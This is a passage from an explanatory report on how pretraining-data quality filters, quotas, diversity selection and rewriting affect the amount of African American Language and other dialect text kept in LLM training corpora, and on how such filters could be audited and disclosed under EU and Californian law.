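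The standard English version scored best on every measure, with especially large leads on trustworthiness and suitability for the role. Ratings fell as the dialect became stronger. The students also rated the strongest versions, which used more than three respellings per turn to suggest pronunciation, as the most offensive. Although the instructions called for the speech of a middle-aged African American woman, raters commented that most of the models sounded like young men.

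The results for speech were different. Eight students compared a standard American voice with an African American voice created from a recorded interview. They preferred the African American voice when it spoke standard English, and light use of African American Language (AAL) also improved its ratings for warmth and similarity to the students. Only the version with the strongest dialect was rated worse than the standard voice on most measures.

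Finch and colleagues suggest several reasons for the preference in text. The models may have exaggerated the dialect or used it in the wrong situations, and users may be used to technology that writes standard English. If the models' poor AAL was the reason, the result could support using better training data. The study was small, all the raters came from one university, and they read or listened to finished conversations instead of having their own.

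Its main limitation here is that it tested only how a chatbot replies. The researchers rewrote the chatbot's turns and left the user's in standard English, so the study cannot show whether AAL speakers want a chatbot to understand them when they write in AAL. A speaker could easily want to be understood in AAL and still prefer replies in standard English.

Preferences may also depend on the task. *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), a survey of Black Americans, asks separately about work and personal assistants, customer service, teaching, and autocomplete for emails and text messages. An autocomplete model that produces only standard English would keep suggesting words the user would not have chosen.

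The interests of AAL speakers are therefore a reason to keep enough genuine AAL in the training data for models to understand it. They are a much weaker reason to make models write AAL unprompted, and they don't justify keeping every page that a detector labels as AAL.

### If the best filter depends on compute

The case for neutrality began with the premise that most of a crawl is useless. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* found that larger training runs benefit from looser filters, which seems to weaken that premise. A page worth discarding in a small run could be worth keeping in a large one, so whether it counts as "low quality" would depend on the size of the run as well as on the page itself.

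In the threshold formula, this corresponds to a lower *J*, the harm done by keeping a useless page. When a model can be trained on only a fraction of the available text, each poor page takes the place of a better one. Poor pages do less harm to a large model trained for a long time, and in Mohri and colleagues' experiments even pages with their words in random order eventually helped. As *J* approaches zero, so does the threshold. Mohri and colleagues liken this to the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's 2019 observation that simpler methods that make better use of growing compute tend to outperform those built on human expertise.

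Nait Saada and colleagues also varied the threshold across model sizes and training lengths, using ordinary quality classifiers with several reference sets, but found no clear trend in the best threshold after allowing for noise. They think the other study found a trend because it relied on extrapolation, and note that it selected pages by their similarity to the benchmarks themselves.

Both results make it harder to defend a particular threshold on performance alone. If the trend is real, the threshold that performed best in small experiments is no guide for a much larger run. If there is no trend, several thresholds may perform about equally well, and engineers cannot use the scores to choose between them. Performance is still relevant in either case, since engineers can measure compute and plan for it.

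## Separate thresholds, domain-aware filtering and rewriting

A developer who thinks a filter removes too much of one group's writing can keep the filter and change how the threshold works. With a stratified threshold, each group of pages has its own cut-off, so its pages compete only with one another:

1. Label every page by group, such as its dialect, register or region.
2. Score every page with the quality classifier as usual.
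3. Within each group, rank the pages by score and keep the same top share, say 10%.
4. Combine the pages that remain from all the groups.

### What a separate threshold changes

In the earlier bell-curve example, 1% of a million pages come from a group whose scores average half a standard deviation lower. A single threshold that keeps the top 10% of the corpus keeps 3.7% of the group's pages, or about 370. A separate threshold for the group keeps 10% of its pages, or 1,000. The final corpus has 100,000 pages either way, and about 630 of them (0.6%) differ.

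The pages removed to make room had only just passed the filter. The group's cut-off falls from 1.28 standard deviations above the corpus average to about 0.8, which is still higher than the scores of nearly four fifths of all pages.

A swap this small should hardly affect benchmark scores. *Recycling the Web* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a much bigger relaxation, keeping the top 20% of pages under DCLM's classifier instead of the top 10%. The average score on DCLM's 22 main tasks fell from 28.9 to 28.2 for models with 1 billion parameters and rose from 36.2 to 36.3 for models with 3 billion. The comparison slightly favors the looser filter, because models trained on the top 10% had to repeat their text more often.

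Separate thresholds replace little of the final corpus in this example mainly because the group is small. If the group made up 20% of the pool, they would replace about 11% of the corpus, and so would protecting twenty different groups of 1% each. The group ends up with 2.7 times as many pages, but it would take an experiment to find out whether a model trained on them would handle the group's writing noticeably better.

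For African American Language (AAL), the swap would be even smaller. If the educational filter had kept pages flagged by the dialect detector at the same rate as other pages, FineWeb-Edu would have about 390 million tokens of flagged text instead of about 12 million, assuming flagged pages are of average length. That would have changed about 0.03% of the corpus.

However, much of that flagged text would not be AAL. If the example's labels were as unreliable as the detector's labels on C4, only about 260 of the 630 extra pages would contain any AAL, and about 130 would be written by native speakers.

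Even with perfect labels, the classifier's scores would still determine which of the group's pages are kept, and they would tend to favor pages similar to the text it was trained to score highly. For AAL, these might be articles in standard English that quote a few lines of the dialect. A developer could instead remove obvious junk and choose at random among the group's remaining pages, but would lose any useful information in the scores.

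A lower threshold can also let in spam. Some groups may score badly because more of their pages are junk, and separate thresholds would still keep each group's top 10%. If only 4% of a group's pages were worth keeping, at least 60% of the pages kept from it would be junk. A minimum score for every group would help, but only if the classifier can recognise junk within the group.

Nvidia's developers ran into this problem with translated text. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on one of the company's open models, they translated web pages from nine languages into English and then applied their quality classifiers. After training started, they found that the classifiers had given high scores to some uninformative pages, such as advertisements and everyday conversations. The conversations might still have been useful for training a model to understand informal language.

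### Choosing a mix of topics and formats

Labelling pages by topic is easier than labelling them by dialect, and developers have taken it much further. Domain-aware filtering takes a page's topic and format into account when judging the page or deciding how much of its kind to keep. Wettig and colleagues built WebOrganizer, the system of 24 topics and 24 formats described earlier, partly for this purpose.

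The topic and format categories overlap very little. They scored 0.10 on a scale where 0 means that a page's topic gives no information about its format and 1 means that it determines the format completely. When the researchers used a program to group pages by their embeddings, the groups followed topic (0.46) much more than format (0.13), so a developer who relied on automatic groups would do little to protect a register.

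To decide how much of each topic to include, Wettig and colleagues adapted a method called RegMix:

1. Train 512 very small models, each on a different mix of topics.
2. Measure how well each model predicts the correct answers to practice questions from MMLU and HellaSwag.
3. Fit a regression that estimates this prediction error from the mix.
4. Search for the mix with the lowest estimated error, without raising any topic above 6.5 times its natural share.

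They repeated the process for formats and multiplied the two sets of shares. If the chosen mix is 20% science and 15% tutorials, for example, science tutorials should make up 3% of the training text. To add a quality filter, they used the mix to set the number of tokens for each combination, then filled it with the pages the classifier scored highest. The threshold therefore varied between combinations, as in the stratified procedure, but the shares came from benchmark results instead of being equal.

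The table shows average scores on nine benchmarks for models with a billion parameters, each trained on 29 billion tokens.

| How pages were chosen | Without the topic and format mix | With the mix |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 51.6% | 54.6% |
| FineWeb-Edu's classifier | 54.2% | 56.2% |
| DCLM's classifier | 55.1% | 56.1% |

Choosing a good mix and then picking pages at random did slightly better than FineWeb-Edu's classifier alone. The mix also corrected the classifier's weakness on HellaSwag, where FineWeb-Edu's selection scored 56.0%, below the 57.5% for random pages. Adding the mix raised the score to 62.5%.

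Wettig and colleagues tuned the mix for HellaSwag and MMLU, so averages that include those two benchmarks overstate its benefit. On the other seven benchmarks, the mix added 3.2 points to random selection, 1.6 to FineWeb-Edu's classifier and 0.7 to DCLM's, and the last gain is small enough to be chance. They warn that the predicted mixes are sensitive to noise and may not suit larger models.

Rebalancing topics and formats seems to harm a model's ability to predict ordinary web text less than quality filtering does. On held-out pages, a model trained on random pages had a perplexity of 12.1, compared with 14.7 for one trained on pages selected by FineWeb-Edu's classifier. A model trained on random pages with the same mix of topics and formats as FineWeb-Edu's selection had a perplexity of 12.9 and kept most of the benchmark gain.

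These quotas are chosen to improve benchmark scores, and the best quotas depend on the benchmark. The best mix for MMLU had much more science and technology, academic writing, and question-and-answer forums. The best mix for HellaSwag had more pages on home and hobbies and on fashion and beauty, and far more tutorials. A developer who wanted to preserve the web's variety could use the same tool to keep an equal share of every topic and format, but would probably lose some of the benchmark gain.

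### Topics and quality in OLMo 3

The *Olmo 3* technical report (2025) describes a similar method on a much larger scale. The models' developers sorted 9.7 billion web pages into WebOrganizer's 24 topics and scored them using a classifier like DCLM's, with chatbot conversations added to its reference set. They then divided each topic into 20 tiers by score, so a page about fashion was ranked only against other pages about fashion.

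They chose the mix of topics by training many small models, as Wettig and colleagues had done, and greatly increased the shares of science, mathematics, technology and software. They measured the effect in bits per byte, which is prediction error per unit of text. The new mix lowered the error by an average of 0.056 across 54 tasks, though it raised the error on 13 of them by up to 0.035.

Instead of using one cut-off, the developers also repeated the best pages. The amount of text taken from a topic is

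tokens used = tokens available × ∫₀¹ *u*(*q*) d*q*,

where *q* is a page's quality rank within its topic, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and *u*(*q*) is the number of times the page appears in training. They chose a separate curve *u* for each topic and allowed at most seven repeats. In their own experiments, this worked better than a single cut-off when good text was scarce.

As a simplified example, suppose a topic has 100 billion tokens. The developer drops the worst 40%, uses the next 55% once and uses the best 5% seven times. Training then includes 55 + 35 = 90 billion tokens, and the best 5% supplies 39% of them.

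When high-scoring pages are repeated, retention rates understate how much a lower-scoring group loses. If a group within this topic scores half a standard deviation lower on average, it keeps about 40% of its pages, compared with 60% for the topic as a whole, so its share of the distinct pages falls to about two thirds of what it was. Its share of the training text falls further, to about 55% of what it was, because few of its pages are among those that appear seven times. This is still much better than the 37% that remains after a single 10% threshold. In the actual OLMo 3 mix, about a third of the web pages appear at least once.

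### Topic quotas and dialects

Whether topic quotas help a dialect depends on why its pages score badly. If its speakers write about the same topics as everyone else but score half a standard deviation lower on each one, keeping the top 10% of each topic keeps 3.7% of their pages, the same share as a single threshold. If they score lower only because they write more about low-scoring topics, the quotas keep 10% of their pages. If topic accounts for half of the gap, the quotas keep about 6.3%.

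Subject quotas probably protect AAL only partly. An equal quota for entertainment would keep some AAL pages about music, but OLMo 3's quotas are unequal and greatly increase the share of science and software, which leaves less room for other subjects.

Format quotas would do more to preserve registers, since WebOrganizer has separate categories for comment sections and creative writing. OLMo 3's developers sorted web pages only by topic. Within each topic, comment threads therefore compete with tutorials and reference articles, which DCLM-style classifiers tend to score higher.

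### Selecting pages that differ from one another

Other researchers have tried to widen the selection without naming any groups in advance, for example by using several classifiers and keeping a page if any of them rates it highly. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) compared the pages that FineWeb-Edu's and DCLM's classifiers rated highly in one Common Crawl snapshot. Both classifiers gave high ratings to only 10% of the pages that at least one of them rated highly.

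The researchers combined DCLM's classifier with two of their own by taking each page's highest score. The combination rated 25% of the text as high quality, compared with 9% to 14% for each classifier alone. The average benchmark score was 59.4%, at least a point higher than with any single classifier. But a page that all three classifiers score low still gets a low score, and two of the three were trained on language models' grades for educational value.

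He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from the Best, Differently*, combined more specialised scores. An OpenAI model graded pages on 11 criteria, including depth of knowledge, practical value and difficulty. Many of the grades were correlated, so the researchers used principal component analysis to turn them into uncorrelated scores. Their method, ODiS, selects the top pages on each of four such scores. Fewer than 2% of the selected pages overlapped between scores.

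A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on ODiS's selection averaged about 66% on five benchmarks, compared with 63.2% for one trained on random pages. He and colleagues found that taking the pages with the best combined grades worked worse than sampling from a wider range, which they attribute to a lack of variety among the top-graded pages. But all 11 grades measure some kind of quality, and one rewards correct spelling, grammar and word choice, so a page in a non-standard dialect would probably score low on that one.

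*Spokes*, a method from Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Spokes*, measures variety by how pages affect a model. For each page, a small model calculates how its parameters would change if it trained on that page. The researchers then compute the G-Vendi score of the whole selection,

G-Vendi = exp( −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ ),

where λᵢ is the share of all the changes that lies along direction *i*. If every page changed the model in the same direction, the score would be 1. If the pages were spread evenly over 100 unrelated directions, it would be 100. Spokes looks for the selection that maximises

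α ln(average quality) + (1 − α) ln(G-Vendi),

where α sets the balance between quality and variety, and the quality scores come from FineWeb-Edu's classifier.

The table shows average scores on ten benchmarks for models with a billion parameters.

| Selection method | DCLM text | FineWeb text |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.5 | 45.1 |
| Quality only | 53.0 | 44.6 |
| Variety only | 52.9 | 45.6 |
| Both | 54.0 | 46.5 |

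Using both gave the best result on each corpus, but one erratic benchmark, BoolQ, inflates the gain on FineWeb. On its yes-or-no questions, the quality-only model scored 49.5% and the random one 64.1%. OLMo 3's developers stopped using BoolQ because models tend to swing between favouring yes and favouring no. Without BoolQ, the advantage of Spokes over quality filtering shrinks from 1.9 points to 0.6 on FineWeb, and from 1.0 to 0.9 on DCLM.

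Spokes might select more dialect text than the other methods do, since Yang found that putting a problem into AAL considerably changed its effect on a model's parameters. But random deletions changed that effect about as much, so a method that rewards unusual parameter changes might select garbled pages just as readily. It is unclear whether adding the quality score would then remove the dialect text along with the garbled pages.

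Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, work with embeddings instead. Their method picks pages step by step, each time giving a candidate page *z* the score

ℓ(*z*) = Σ *z*ᵢ² / (σᵢ² + λ),

where *z*ᵢ is how far the page's embedding extends in direction *i*, σᵢ² is how common that direction already is among the chosen pages, and λ is a small constant. A page scores highly if it points in a direction that few chosen pages share. One lying along a direction that accounts for 1% of the selection would score about ten times as high as one along a direction that accounts for 10%.

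The researchers compared this with DCLM's classifier, using each to keep 40% of the same web text. The table gives average accuracy on seven general benchmarks and the error in predicting program code, in bits per byte.

| Selection method | General benchmarks | Error on code |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 47.7% | 2.73 |
| DCLM's classifier | 50.2% | 2.67 |
| Leverage scores | 48.9% | 2.56 |

DCLM's classifier did better than a method that selects for variety on general benchmarks, but worse on code. The gap in code remained when 30% of the training text was code from a separate collection. Ma and colleagues conclude that the classifier keeps too little code-related text, and report that other open quality classifiers have the same problem. The text DCLM's classifier selected was still better for code than random pages.

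Developers test for code, so they can notice when a filter under-selects it and add more, but the same loss in a dialect could go unnoticed if no benchmark includes that dialect. None of these methods takes into account who wrote the text. A selection could cover every subject in the crawl, with very varied embeddings, and still consist almost entirely of edited standard English.

### Rewriting discarded pages

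Another approach is to train on low-scoring pages after a language model has rewritten them. For Nemotron-CC, Su and colleagues had a 12-billion-parameter model rewrite low-quality pages in the style of Wikipedia. They split each page into short segments and told the model to keep factual details such as numbers. The model turned about 400 billion tokens of low-quality text into 336 billion tokens of tidier text.

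Su and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each, one with the original low-quality pages and one with the rewritten versions. Rewriting raised the average score on ten benchmarks from 52.5% to 54.0%. The CommonSenseQA score rose by 4.7 points, but the MMLU score fell from 48.2% to 47.1%. They think the rewriting may have introduced false information, but they did not check the new text against the originals. They also list loss of variety as an open risk.

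Nguyen and colleagues gave their rewriter more freedom. Their method, ReWire, prompts Llama 3.3 70B to work out what a page is for, plan how it could serve that purpose better, and write an improved version. A classifier selects the best 10% of the new texts, and the developer mixes them with the best original pages. About 82% of the rewritten texts that passed came from pages that DCLM's filter would have discarded.

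At 7 billion parameters, adding these texts raised the average on DCLM's 22 main tasks from 42.0 to 44.5 and the MMLU score from 32.6% to 44.7%. Doubling the supply of web text instead raised the average only to 42.5. However, models with 3 billion parameters did worse when trained on rewritten text alone (an average of 31.7) than when trained on the best original pages (36.2).

It is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the discarded pages. Llama is a much larger model with a great deal of knowledge, and Nguyen and colleagues intended it to fill gaps in the originals. When a page was short or contained little information, the rewrite could differ a lot from it. Some of the improvement on MMLU may therefore come from knowledge that Llama added and the smaller model learned.

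Yu and Xiong (2025), in *RePro*, tried to keep rewrites closer to their source. They trained small models to rewrite pages, rewarding them for improving quality and for keeping the meaning, layout and approximate length. The table shows their comparison of rewriting methods on 22 tasks, based on DCLM's main set but without CommonSenseQA. Half of the distinct training text was rewritten in every case but the first.

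| Training text | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Best original pages only | 28.6 | 35.4 |
| With Wikipedia-style rewrites | 28.3 | 34.0 |
| With ReWire's texts | 29.0 | 35.6 |
| With RePro's texts | 29.7 | 36.7 |

RePro did best with a rewriter of only a billion parameters, which cannot have added much knowledge of its own. In a smaller experiment, removing the rewards for staying faithful to the original lowered the average score from 21.7 to 19.5. Preserving what a page says seems to help the trained model, and is fairer to the writer.

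OLMo 3's developers had less success with rewritten text. They tested five of Nemotron-CC's collections in a later stage of pretraining, and four of them, including Wikipedia-style rewrites, gave worse results than natural web pages. They kept only the fifth, a set of questions and answers about web pages. They compared the collections with text they had already filtered, so rewriting may still improve poor pages.

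### Whether a rewritten page keeps its voice

Rewriting can preserve most of a text's facts. Yu and Xiong listed the key points in 30,000 original texts and checked whether the rewritten versions supported, omitted or contradicted them. RePro preserved 95% of the points and omitted far fewer than the Wikipedia-style method or ReWire.

A rewrite could score 100% on that test without keeping any phrase of the original. Yu and Xiong sampled 100 of RePro's texts and found that its most common change was paraphrasing, which can correct grammar and make sentences more fluent. A rewriter trained mostly on standard English may well treat a dialect's grammar as an error. For instance, a proofreading program would probably insert "is" into AAL's "he running".

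Rewriting also reduces variety in wording. Nguyen and colleagues counted the different pairs of neighbouring words in equal amounts of text and found the most in the original web pages. ReWire's texts had slightly fewer, and Wikipedia-style rewrites and other synthetic text had fewer still.

*Voice Under Revision* (2026) provides more direct evidence on voice, though from outside pretraining. It measured how three language models changed 13 markers of style in personal narratives. Features such as contractions and first-person references help make these narratives sound like a particular person. All three models shifted all 13 markers in the same direction, whether the prompt asked them to improve the text or just rewrite it. Asking them to preserve the author's voice made the changes smaller but mostly did not alter their direction.

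Personal narratives differ from the average web page, but the finding fits an example from Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, whose rewriter turned a cheerful tea review into a report about "a user". If different models move text towards the same style, a developer cannot restore much variety by using several rewriters.

A rewriter can also lose the meaning of text written in a dialect. *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023) includes examples of models converting AAL into standard English. A human translated "It used to be broken controllers" as "There used to be broken controllers", while GPT-3 produced "It used to be malfunctioning controllers." The model replaced "broken" with a more formal word but kept "It", which here means "There". Current models are much better, but a rewriter that processes billions of pages has to use little compute per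 page, and RePro's has only a billion parameters.

A developer could avoid the problem by adding to a page instead of replacing it. In the question-and-answer collection that OLMo 3's developers kept, each passage keeps its original wording and is followed by the generated questions and answers. Nvidia made this collection only from pages that its classifiers had rated highly. Adding questions and answers to low-scoring pages in the same way would preserve their dialect and register, along with any errors and spam.

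## Documenting and testing what a filter removes

Before developers can set separate thresholds or quotas, they need to know what their filter removes and from whom. They seldom publish this. For a quality classifier, a useful record would contain:

- the reference set, or the grading instructions if a language model supplied the grades
- the threshold
- the benchmarks the developer used to choose the threshold, including any on which stricter filtering lowered scores
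- retention rates, both overall and for each dialect, register or group of writers the developer can identify.

Readers cannot work out the retention rates from the other items, because the same gap in average scores can reflect a small loss or a large one. The rates should cover every filtering step in order. A comparison of FineWeb with FineWeb-Edu, for instance, misses whatever the language filter already removed. Ideally, the developer would also keep a random sample of discarded pages so that other people could check groups the developer hadn't considered.

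### Datasheets and data statements

Two 2018 proposals for documenting datasets partly cover what a filter removes. *Datasheets for Datasets* is a list of questions for dataset creators, including whether they cleaned or preprocessed the data (for example, by "removal of instances"), whether they saved the raw data, and whether the cleaning software is available. If they did clean or preprocess the data, they should also describe how. Creators are supposed to read the questions before cleaning, while they can still keep a copy of what they discard.

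Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for language datasets. These mainly describe the language variety, the speakers and the situation in which people spoke or wrote. They also include a "curation rationale", which explains which texts the creators selected and why, but readers have to infer who was left out.

Neither format requires retention rates by group. A developer could complete a datasheet by writing that a classifier removed low-quality pages. But anyone with the raw data and the software can calculate the rates, as Dodge and colleagues did for C4's blocklist.

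### How to audit a filter

An audit that went all the way from the filter to the finished model would have five steps:

1. Choose texts whose authorship or dialect is known, and a comparison group of similar texts.
2. Run the actual filter on both, with its actual threshold.
3. Compare the two retention rates, with margins of error.
4. Compare them again with topic and length held fixed.
5. Train small models with and without the removed text.

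The knowledge in step 1 should come from a source other than the text, such as the writer's own description or a corpus that linguists recorded from speakers. An automatic detector adds its own errors to the audit, such as the false positives among the C4 pages flagged as African American Language (AAL).

For step 3, suppose the filter keeps *k*₁ of *n*₁ pages from the group and *k*₂ of *n*₂ from the comparison texts. The ratio of the retention rates is

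*R* = (*k*₁ / *n*₁) / (*k*₂ / *n*₂),

and its 95% margin of error runs approximately from *R* / *m* to *R* × *m*, where

*m* = exp( 1.96 × √(1/*k*₁ − 1/*n*₁ + 1/*k*₂ − 1/*n*₂) ).

In the earlier bell-curve example, a strict filter kept 10% of all pages but only 3.7% of the group's pages. The table shows how many pages an auditor would need to test to detect a difference of that size.

| Pages tested in each group | Group's pages kept | Comparison pages kept | Ratio | Margin of error |
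|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.13 to 1.23 |
| 1,000 | 37 | 100 | 0.37 | 0.26 to 0.53 |
| 10,000 | 370 | 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.33 to 0.42 |

With 100 pages in each group, the audit could not rule out equal treatment, even though the true difference is large. Precision depends mostly on how many pages survive, so testing a stricter filter requires a larger sample. The formula also assumes that the pages are independent. A thousand pages from ten websites would give a much less precise estimate than one page from each of a thousand websites.

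An auditor can hold topic and length fixed by using a regression or by running the filter on two versions of the same text. The paired problems in ReDial, the benchmark Yang used, would make a convenient first test. But they are exam-style problems, so the result might not apply to blogs or forum posts.

The audit should report the ratio both with and without these controls. If a filter removes AAL pages because they are about music, controlling for topic will shrink or eliminate the difference, but the pages will still be missing from the training data. The uncontrolled ratio shows how much text the group loses, and the controlled one helps show whether the filter is responding to the dialect itself.

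For step 5, the auditor could train one model on the filter's normal selection and another on the same selection with its lowest-scoring pages replaced by the group's discarded pages. The auditor should train both models on the same number of tokens, repeat the training with several random seeds, and evaluate the models on the usual benchmarks and on new writing by the group.

This is difficult for small groups. For example, restoring the flagged AAL pages missing from FineWeb-Edu would change only about 9 million tokens in a training run of 30 billion, so the effect could easily be too small to measure. The auditor could add more AAL, but would then be measuring how useful the text is rather than how much harm the filter did.

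### What published audits have covered

No published audit appears to have taken all five steps. The table compares four of the main audits and also includes the FineWeb team's comparison of two models.

| Study | Known authorship or dialect | Retention rates | Topic and length held fixed | Models trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodge and colleagues | no, used a detector | yes | no | no |
| Gururangan and colleagues | yes, school locations | no, average scores | partly | no |
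| Lucy and colleagues | yes, self-descriptions | yes | partly | no |
| Deas and colleagues | partly | only by comparing corpora | no | no |
| Penedo and colleagues | no, tweets sorted by a detector | no | no | yes |

The studies that examined writers most carefully did not train models, and the FineWeb team trained models but did not calculate how much of any group's writing the filter had removed. A researcher could fairly easily combine the two approaches by running FineWeb-Edu's public classifier on the collection of self-descriptions and web pages that Lucy and colleagues released.

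Poor documentation limits which filters outsiders can audit. Lucy and colleagues chose ten filters that earlier papers had described well enough to rebuild, and they note that others were described too vaguely or not at all.

### What open developers release

RedPajama-v2, an open corpus from the company Together AI, includes more than 40 automatic quality measures for its pages. Users decide which measures to apply and where to set the threshold. Audits are much easier because the low-scoring pages are still in the corpus, and Deas and colleagues used RedPajama-v2 for their audit. However, users may simply copy a threshold from someone else.

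FineWeb's developers made the choice themselves and published the experiments behind it, along with the corpus before and after educational filtering. Their paper includes a short bias analysis of which words occur near terms for different groups of people, but this does not measure whose writing the filter kept.

Most open models come with much less documentation. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable downloadable models and found that none included the description of training data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI.

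### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Developers who don't comply risk a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. They have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025.

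The template barely covers quality filtering. Its only question about removing text concerns illegal content, and a note there excludes "data selection practices, for example to increase the capability of the model". Developers give the size of their training data after preprocessing, as one of three very broad ranges, so readers cannot calculate how much the filters removed.

In another field of the template, a developer who used only part of a large public dataset must indicate the general approach to selecting that part. Applying a quality filter to Common Crawl seems to count as such a selection, although the template does not mention filters there.

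The omissions are partly deliberate. The European Commission says it wanted to protect trade secrets, including exactly how developers curate their data. But it also hoped the summaries would help companies building on a model assess the diversity of its training data, so that they could protect people from discrimination and respect linguistic and cultural diversity. It is hard for these companies to assess that diversity without knowing whose writing the filters removed.

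The AI Act also requires developers to prepare more detailed technical documentation, covering methods such as cleaning and filtering. They must give it to the EU's AI Office on request but need not publish it, and some open models are exempt. The office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

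California's Training Data Transparency Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data in twelve categories, one of which is how they cleaned, filtered or otherwise altered it (Orr, *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, 2026). A general description is enough, and PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reported that early filings by OpenAI and Anthropic offered little more. Neither the EU template nor the Californian law requires a developer to publish how much text a filter removed or whose text it was.

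### What companies disclose

The EU rules have at least increased the number of summaries. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz could find only four, plus a similar document from Microsoft that did not mention the law (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. The AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group where two of them work, had found 39 by early August. Its online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80, along with 46 models that appear to need a summary and lack one.

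Developers have published more public summaries, but without much more detail. AI Accountability Lab grades each summary from A+ to F for transparency and for usefulness. Small and open developers have the best grades, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta mostly have Cs and Ds. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the group complains of vague wording, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may" use a method to filter illegal content. Readers can learn little about quality filtering even from an A+, because the grades measure how well a developer completed the template.

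OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the model's text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety". It names Common Crawl as a source and states that the corpus was meant to have broad topical, geographic and linguistic coverage, but gives no evidence of how much the filters help or hinder that coverage. Its sentence about "quality filtering, deduplication, and safety filtering" also appears in OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also names Common Crawl, but mentions filtering only as a way to remove illegal content.

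The table compares OpenAI's summary with the published record for the two open corpora.

| Information | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference set or grading instructions | published | published | not given |
| Threshold | 3 out of 5 | top 10% | not given |
| Benchmarks used to choose it | published | published | not given |
| Share kept by the last filter | about 9% of tokens | 10% of documents | not given |
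| Retention rates by dialect or group of writers | not given | not given | not given |

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators and found that training data was among the subjects they were most secretive about. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just over 40 in 2025. The two averages are not strictly comparable because the index changed its indicators and added companies, but some companies also stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before.

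Three of the indicators cover whether a company discloses its data-processing methods, the purpose of each one and how it carries them out. A company could therefore get full marks on all three without revealing how much text its filters removed from any group.

### Cost, trade secrets and privacy

Running the filter is a small part of an audit's cost, because an audit needs only thousands of pages, while the FineWeb team had to score trillions of tokens. Even a random sample of a million discarded pages, at around five kilobytes each, would take up about five gigabytes. Training models and paying people to check dialect labels cost more, but a developer who already trains small models to choose a threshold could test those same models on more kinds of writing.

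Trade secrecy is a stronger objection to publishing some parts of the record than others. A reference set that took months to find could help a competitor, as could a large collection of scored pages. The competitor could train a classifier to imitate the scores, as the FineWeb team did with Llama's grades. Retention rates for twenty groups would reveal far less, so a company could publish those and let an independent auditor examine the rest in confidence.

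xAI has taken the secrecy argument to court. It argues that California's law forces it to reveal trade secrets and violates its right to free speech. A federal court rejected the challenge in March 2026, and xAI is appealing, as Orr reports. Orr adds that copyright lawsuits give developers another reason to say little. On the other side, IBM scored 95 out of 100 on the transparency index, so a commercial developer can evidently disclose a great deal and stay in business.

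Privacy limits what an audit can measure. Lucy and colleagues did not study race or gender, partly because website owners state them less often and the researchers might have assigned them wrongly. As a result, the study can't show whether filters treat writers of different races differently.

However, an audit needs only a few thousand texts from people who have described themselves or agreed to take part in research, so nobody has to label a whole corpus. The auditor can publish totals without naming anyone, though members of very small groups could still be identifiable. People who describe themselves on their own websites also have not agreed to be studied.

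### Whether disclosure changes filters

Orr argues that a list of what a dataset contains does not explain why its creators chose those contents or how anyone could contest the choice. Developers build datasets by trial and error, then describe the process as a tidy series of steps, which hides the other decisions they could have made. Developers can fix this by also publishing the options they rejected, as Li and colleagues did for DCLM.

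Even good disclosure may not change what developers do. Dodge and colleagues published their findings on C4's blocklist in 2021, and Gururangan and colleagues published their criticism of quality filters a year later. Yet FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, both released in 2024, used stricter filters that gave better benchmark scores, and both contain an even smaller share of text flagged as AAL than C4 does.

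Because C4's filtering rules were public, the FineWeb team could test them and replace the punctuation rule with a milder one. The team knew how much text each rule removed, but not how much of any dialect was lost.

Retention rates could provide that figure, but someone would still have to act on it. A developer could decide in advance to reconsider any filter that keeps a group's useful pages at less than half the usual rate. A company choosing a model for customers who write in AAL could ask for the retention rate for AAL text before buying, then test how well the model understands those customers' writing.
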